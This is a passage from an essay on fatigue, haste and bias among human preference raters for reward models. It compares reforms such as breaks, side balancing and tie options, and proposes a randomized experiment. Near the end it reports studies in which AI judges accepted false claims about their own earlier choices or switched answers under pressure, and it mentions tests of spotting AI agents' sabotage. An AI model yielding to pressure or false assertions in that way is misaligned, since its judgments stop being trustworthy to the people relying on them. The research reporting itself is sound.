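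ICLR 2025 and ICML 2026 both randomly assigned different conditions within one conference. Zhong has no experimental results and doubts that conferences can properly compare different rules, since nobody can rerun the same conference, but random assignment doesn't require a rerun. Organisers could use this method to test points, for example by offering some randomly chosen reviewers a bonus for taking part in discussions.

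Some AI conferences already use financial incentives. Zhong notes that ICML 2026 gave free registration to its top 25% of reviewers, and that IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charged authors $100 for each paper after their first. Neither conference tested whether its policy improved reviews.

### Has anyone tested a lighter load?

Boudreau describes trials of training, procedures or incentives, but none of them randomly gave some reviewers fewer items, or limited how long they could work in one session, and then measured the quality of their judgments. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues mention "reviewer fatigue" as a possible side effect of giving each grant reviewer more proposals, but this warning doesn't show how much quality would suffer.

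The closest trial reduced the number of reviews needed. In 2007, Johnston and colleagues reported an experiment with 351 submissions to *Annals of Neurology*. Editors could reject weak papers immediately among 263 of the submissions, and they sent the other 88 to reviewers. Screening cut the average number of reviewers per submission from 2.3 to 0.7 and the time to a decision from 48 days to 18.

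The journal accepted 9.5% of the screened papers and 12.5% of the others. With so few papers, screening could have lowered the acceptance rate by as much as 11 percentage points or raised it by 5. Reviewers gave the accepted papers in both groups similar ratings for impact, but those ratings can't show whether editors turned away good papers. The researchers also didn't measure whether reviewers with fewer requests did better work.

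Shorter applications reduce the work per item rather than the number of items. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues describe funders that cut a research plan from 25 pages to 12 or limited a proposal to 1,200 words, which took applicants an average of seven days to write. But shorter applications aren't always easier to judge. When the US National Science Foundation tried two-page summaries, reviewers asked for four pages.

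A much larger change began in October 2026, when ACL Rolling Review started limiting submissions to what its reviewers can handle. A paper is guaranteed a review only if it comes with a qualified person who agrees to serve, and each person can cover at most two papers. If every paper needs three reviews and everyone covers two papers, each person will still write six reviews on average.

The policy also limits authors to 20 submissions, including no more than five as first author. Similar limits would have affected few people at ICLR 2025, where fewer than 50 authors had more than 20 submissions and fewer than 25 had more than four as first author. Zhong expects authors to respond to such limits by dropping their names from some papers instead of submitting less. The requirement to supply reviewers should therefore affect workloads more than the limits on authors. But it applies to everyone,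 so there will be no randomly chosen group with a heavier load for comparison.

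## Which of those reforms would help preference raters?

Randomising which reply appears on the left and letting raters say they have no preference should both help, and neither greatly reduces the number of useful labels. Breaks, shorter sessions and hourly pay are sensible, but there is little evidence that they improve preference labels. Asking more raters about each pair reduces random error but not a bias they share.

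A reform that works on peer reviewers will help preference raters only if it targets the kind of error raters make and the conditions that make it work also exist in labelling. Even then, someone has to test it on raters. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate for a rater who normally spends two minutes on each comparison, or 30 labels an hour.

| Remedy | Error it targets | Does the mechanism exist in labelling? | Tried on raters? | Labels lost per hour |
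|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding model names | Shared bias | Only when comparing different models | In use, effect not measured | None |
| Balancing left and right | Shared bias | Yes | Yes | None |
| Three raters per pair | Random error | Yes | Yes | None, but two-thirds fewer pairs |
| Written reasons | Carelessness | Partly, since few people read them | Yes, as a check, with poor results | 10, if a reason takes a minute |
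| Gold and repeated items | Reveal both kinds | Yes | In use, benefit not measured | 2–3, if they make up 5–10% of the work |
| Regular breaks | Fatigue | Yes | On language test scorers | 5–8 |
| Hourly pay | Rushing | Yes | No controlled comparison | Unknown |
| "No preference" option | Both kinds | Yes | Partly | Up to 8, mostly uninformative |
| AI that splits up replies | Random error, but may add shared bias | Yes | Yes | About 4 |

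For random error, we can work out how much extra accuracy would justify the lost labels. The number of labels needed to rank a close pair is proportional to $1/(q-0.5)^2$, where $q$ is the rater's accuracy. If a rater produces $L$ labels an hour, the value of that hour is therefore proportional to

$$V = L\,(q-0.5)^2$$

A reform that cuts the number of labels from 30 to 20 has to raise accuracy from 75% to about 81% to break even. This calculation doesn't apply to biases that raters share.

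### Hiding names and balancing sides

Hiding authors' names reduces the effect of prestige in peer review. Hiding model names matters when a company compares its model with a rival's, but not when both replies come from the same model, as they often do. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a careful version, in which raters saw replies labelled only A and B, with no model names, training methods or automatic scores. Raters may still recognise a model by its style.

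Balancing how often each model's reply appears on the left and right helps with any pair. Suppose a tired rater clicks the left-hand reply without reading in 20% of cases. If the new model always appears on the left, it will win 60% of comparisons against an equally good rival. With random placement it will win 50%, because the careless clicks no longer favour either model. Ranking a close pair will still take about 1.6 times as many labels as it would without those clicks.

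Thomas and colleagues recommend balancing sides. They also recommend releasing the outputs of all the compared systems at the same time, so that time of day affects them equally.

### More raters, or more pairs?

If three raters are each right 84% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 93% of the time:

$$0.84^3 + 3 \times 0.84^2 \times 0.16 = 0.93$$

Combining real raters' judgments improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of an average of about 5.5 raters was right 80.6% of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote of just five would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters evidently made mistakes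 on many of the same sentences.

Voting can reduce accuracy when most people are wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions from nine datasets. Majority votes were more accurate than individual answers overall (49.9% against 43.5%), but less accurate in a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents (42.2% against 43.8%), although a gap that small could be chance.

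Using three raters per pair also means a third as many pairs for the same money. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compares spreading a fixed budget over more items with concentrating it on fewer, using three datasets of emotion labels. Spreading the budget predicted raters' labels better at all 15 budget levels, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. The paper warns that this isn't a universal rule. For training a reward model, though, the default should probably be one rater on most pairs and several on a small random sample, which is enough to measure disagreement.

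### Written reasons and known answers

Written reasons are a weak check on raters. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices, the reasons they gave for replies they had rejected were as long as the reasons for their real choices and took as long to write. A company that screened raters by the length of their explanations would not have detected the swapped choices.

Giving reasons might still improve raters' choices if they expect somebody to read those reasons. Wu suggests making raters state their criteria before they choose, so that they can't invent a justification afterwards. This seems more promising, but the swap experiment didn't test it. If it adds a minute to a two-minute comparison, it has to raise accuracy from 75% to 81% to be worth the time, as calculated above.

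Training at the start of a project doesn't prevent later decline. The three students who labelled Setswana tweets had two training rounds on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements between rounds, but their agreement still fell. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that raters relabel a small fixed set from the training round at the start of each new batch. They also suggest an alert when a rater's average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8, but the fixed set is the better check because run length also depends on the mix of items.

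Practice may help more than training. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters, individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. They attribute this to practice, but the pace had also dropped, from 25.2 ratings an hour to an average of 13.0 across the later experiments. Some of those experiments gave raters AI assistance, which may have slowed them down. If the practised raters worked at that pace, an hour of their rating was worth slightly less by the formula above than an hour in the first round, despite the higher accuracy.

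Gold items can show whether accuracy falls during a session, but only when results are pooled across many raters. Detecting a drop from 84% to 74% with 80% probability takes about 256 gold items early in sessions and 256 late. A rater who judges 70 pairs a day, 5% of them gold, would need about 146 working days to see that many, while a hundred such raters would together need about a day and a half. Gold items are therefore useful for deciding how long everyone's shifts should be, but one rater sees too few in an afternoon to justify a penalty.

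Questions of taste have no correct answer, so a gold item on style only checks whether the rater agrees with the company. Showing the same rater a pair twice avoids this problem.

### Breaks, session caps and hourly pay

*BanglaMemeX* (2026) describes a strict schedule. Annotators labelled 3,000 Bengali memes over three months, in blocks of 45–50 minutes followed by compulsory breaks of 10–15 minutes. A soft cap limited each person to about 40–50 memes in a working day of 6–7 hours. The team chose the cap because annotators reported losing concentration beyond it, particularly on sarcasm and offensiveness. The team didn't compare this schedule with another, so we don't know whether it improved the labels.

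The breaks took up 17–25% of working time. If raters would otherwise be right 75% of the time, the breaks make up for the lost time once accuracy reaches 77–79%. They may reduce output by less than this assumes, because the English test scorers who worked in shorter sessions were also more productive. A company can also cap sessions without losing any labels by hiring more people for fewer hours each, although it then has to train more people.

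A more elaborate idea is to give work to the least tired raters. Mortágua tested a system that assigns items based on raters' mood and fatigue, but only in a simulation of two working days.

Hourly pay removes a reason to rush but doesn't stop people from getting tired. The Bing raters and the Setswana students both earned hourly wages, and their labels still changed over time. Paying journal reviewers made them faster without changing the quality of their reviews, but the payment was a bonus for finishing, which is closer to a fee per task. A fair trial would randomly assign raters to an hourly wage or a task fee with the same expected earnings, then compare both accuracy and output.

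### Letting raters say "no preference"

When two replies are equally good, raters who are forced to choose either pick at random or go by something irrelevant. Suppose a quarter of pairs are toss-ups, and raters pick the longer reply in 60% of them. That alone would shift the whole dataset 2.5 percentage points towards longer replies, close to the 3-point shift that could take a style from 50% to 77% of a model's outputs in the earlier example.

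According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), few datasets of human preferences let raters express indifference. Raters use the option when they have it. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26.32% of labels are ties in MultiPref, a public dataset with four labels per pair. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties in Chatbot Arena votes are more common when the two models are close in quality, with a median tie rate of 21.1% among the closest pairs of models. We would expect this pattern if most ties reflected raters' honest judgments.

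Developers often discard ties, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. If 45 raters choose A, 35 choose B and 20 call it a tie, A's share is 56% without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a vote for each side. The difference grows with the number of ties. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that ties carry information about shared indifference, and cites work in which including them improved preference learning.

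A tired rater can also choose a tie to avoid reading the replies. A platform can check for this by counting ties on gold pairs with an obvious winner and seeing whether they become more common late in a session. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* describes a further option, "both bad / cannot judge", which keeps two poor replies from counting as equally good ones.

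Raters can also be asked how strong their preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs that raters had called "much better", because raters often changed their minds about the "slightly better" ones. This gives a cleaner test but leaves out the close calls. Du let raters express doubt with sliders and reports that this took 15.7% less time than a simple choice. Only five people used each format, though, so a few fast workers could explain the difference.

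### Splitting a long comparison into parts

Long replies are tiring to compare, but an AI model can break them into short claims. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that lists the claims in each reply, fades the less relevant ones and draws lines between similar claims. Each of 160 people recruited on Prolific compared five pairs of replies with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3% with the new interface, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer.

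By the formula above, a label at 66.3% accuracy is worth almost twice as much as one at 61.6%, so the interface would be worth using whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about 19 seconds. But "accuracy" here meant matching the labels in Anthropic's public dataset, which came from crowdworkers who often disagreed with Anthropic's own researchers. The interface may have helped people judge better, or it may have drawn their attention to whatever the original crowdworkers had noticed. The study also used only ten pairs, after removing those that needed specialist knowledge or differed greatly in length.

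Because one model selects the claims that matter for every rater, the fading could bias them all in the same way, so Shi and colleagues keep the full text available. One participant warned that people might analyse the parts and never form an impression of the whole, and the researchers agree that the interface doesn't suit judgments of tone or coherence.

Other tests of splitting have had very mixed results. Xu and colleagues had a model, GPT-5-mini, divide questions into an average of nine parts, answer the parts it was confident about, leave the rest to people, and then combine the answers. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of unaided people on questions about long texts, the same on tests of detecting deception, and 41.7 points lower on hard science questions. In the deception tests, the parts covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the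 speaker was behaving suspiciously.

Even the 25-point gain is weak evidence about human judgment, because the model sent people only 0.5% of the parts of those questions. All these figures also come from only 122 questions across eight datasets.

Showing raters the AI's own opinion is riskier. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. When raters saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, they did better than unaided raters if it was right and worse if it was wrong. Only showing search results and quotations without a verdict helped overall, raising accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This benefit disappeared once raters had more practice, and showing verdicts with reasoning and confidence then made them less accurate overall.

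Hiding the verdict isn't always enough. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the model's overall answer was correct, but raters saw only its sub-questions, some already answered. The sub-questions gave them more ways to reach a wrong answer. This is a single case, and the researchers picked it because assistance had an unusually large effect. But tired raters would have good reason to accept prefilled answers, so a platform should test any such tool both early and late in a session.

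### What a platform can do that a journal can't

A labelling platform can check a rater's consistency by repeating a pair, which an editor can hardly do with a manuscript, or by rewording an item. In data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, one person rated a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness and a near-identical request at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Exact repeats test consistency better, because two wordings are rarely perfectly equivalent.

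Ghafouri and colleagues say a small repeated subset is enough to be useful, in reply to critics who object that such checks are too expensive to run on everything. Nobody knows how small the subset can be. If repeats made up 5% of the work, a rater would do three or four a day.

Platforms can also randomise the order and timing of items and record how long each one takes, but many don't keep or share the records that would make this useful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that the datasets available to researchers often include timestamps but usually lack information on breaks, workload, time on task and what a rater had seen before.

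Researchers could start studying fatigue and haste with existing data. Jain and colleagues' 475 raters gave an average of 42 ratings each in the first round, but the analysis used at most the first 28 from each person, so that fast workers wouldn't dominate. By these figures, it left out nearly half of about 20,000 ratings, all from later in people's work. Every sentence had a known answer, so comparing each person's early and late ratings would be an easy first test of fatigue. MultiPref records the time spent on each label and includes two expert labels per pair, so researchers could also check whether a crowdworker's quick choices match the experts' less often than the same person's slow ones. But raters chose their own pace, so this wouldn't show the effect of a time limit.

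### An experiment with session length and time limits

A labelling company could settle much of this by randomly assigning session length and time limits. Two hundred raters, all on the same hourly wage, would each work four hours a day on four days. On two of the days they would work without a break, and on the other two they would work in one-hour blocks with at least an hour's rest between them. Under each schedule, the limit would be two minutes per pair on one day and six on the other. The company would randomize the order of the four days, the pairs each rater sees, and which output in each pair appears on the left.

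The one-hour blocks span at least seven hours, so starting times would have to vary enough for both schedules to cover the same times of day. Otherwise, researchers couldn't separate the effect of rest from the daily swings in scores seen at Bing.

About 10% of the pairs would be gold items on which rested experts had agreed. The better reply would be longer in half of these and shorter in the other half. Another 5% of the pairs would be repeats from an earlier day. If raters used all the time allowed, each schedule would produce 24,000 labels under the short limit and 8,000 under the long one, for a total of 64,000 across both schedules. The 3,200 hours of work would cost $64,000 at $20 an hour. Each schedule would have 3,200 gold labels, enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about 3 percentage points if one rater's mistakes are roughly independent of each other.

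The company would then train separate reward models on the labels from each of the four conditions. Using 6,000 labels from each would show whether the labels differ in quality. Using all the labels from each would show which condition gives the best result for the same wages, because a short limit may produce worse labels but three times as many. Training several models on random halves of one condition's labels would show how much reward models differ by chance.

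Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of the result, since Wu found that it hardly changes when a tenth of the labels are wrong. The company should also measure the score gaps and how strongly scores depend on length. In one of Wu's models, the correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half of them were swapped at random. Random label errors can therefore bias the reward model towards length, even if no rater favours long replies.

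The gold items would help separate the two causes, because raters who favour longer replies should make most of their extra mistakes on pairs where the better reply is shorter. Four hours is half a normal shift, so finding no effect wouldn't rule out an effect over an eight-hour day.

### Should AI judges replace tired raters?

AI judges don't get tired, and they cost very little. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts the price of a GPT-4o preference label at $0.0011 and cites a price of $0.67 for one from a human annotation service, about 600 times as much. AI judges can also be more accurate when there is a right answer. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority of human raters.

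*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and AI-generated preference data on the same budgets. AI-generated data trained good models for very little money, but the benefit soon levelled off. Human data needed more than ten times the budget to match or beat it on helpfulness, and did not catch up on summarisation within the budgets tested. The experiments used small models, so the results could differ for large ones.

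The main objection is that AI judges learn from people and can inherit their biases. The reward models that preferred padded and jargon-filled replies had learned from human choices and exaggerated the biases in them. An AI judge also applies the same bias to every pair, while a workforce of different people makes at least some different mistakes. Asking the AI judge 50 times, as Jain and colleagues did, averages out its random variation but not its consistent mistakes.

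AI judges have weaknesses of their own. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two replies and explain why, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4–33% of cases. Some models were much easier to fool when they hadn't first explained their choice. DeepSeek-R1, for example, accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but pressed it to change, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Most labelling systems ask a judge only once and don't challenge its answer, so these results matter more for systems in which judges debate or revise their answers.

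People can still catch some of an AI judge's mistakes. On the 280 sentences where Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and also showing them the search evidence raised it to 91.3%. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar division of labour, too little to distinguish from chance. On the deception tests, their model's confidence was useless for finding its mistakes, so it couldn't be used to choose which cases to send to people. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and stronger judges probably leave fewer factual errors for people to find.

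That argument doesn't apply when the question is which reply people prefer. An AI judge can only predict their preference, and somebody has to check the prediction against real people's ratings. Those raters should be rested, because their labels also determine whether the AI judge looks accurate.

A company can more easily afford good working conditions if it needs fewer human labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, and AI extended their work to millions more pairs. Their work made up a couple of per cent of the final data, but the paper credits it with most of the improvement. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs had made almost no difference. If people supply 2% of the labels and breaks take up 20% of their time, the company would lose 0.4% of its data.
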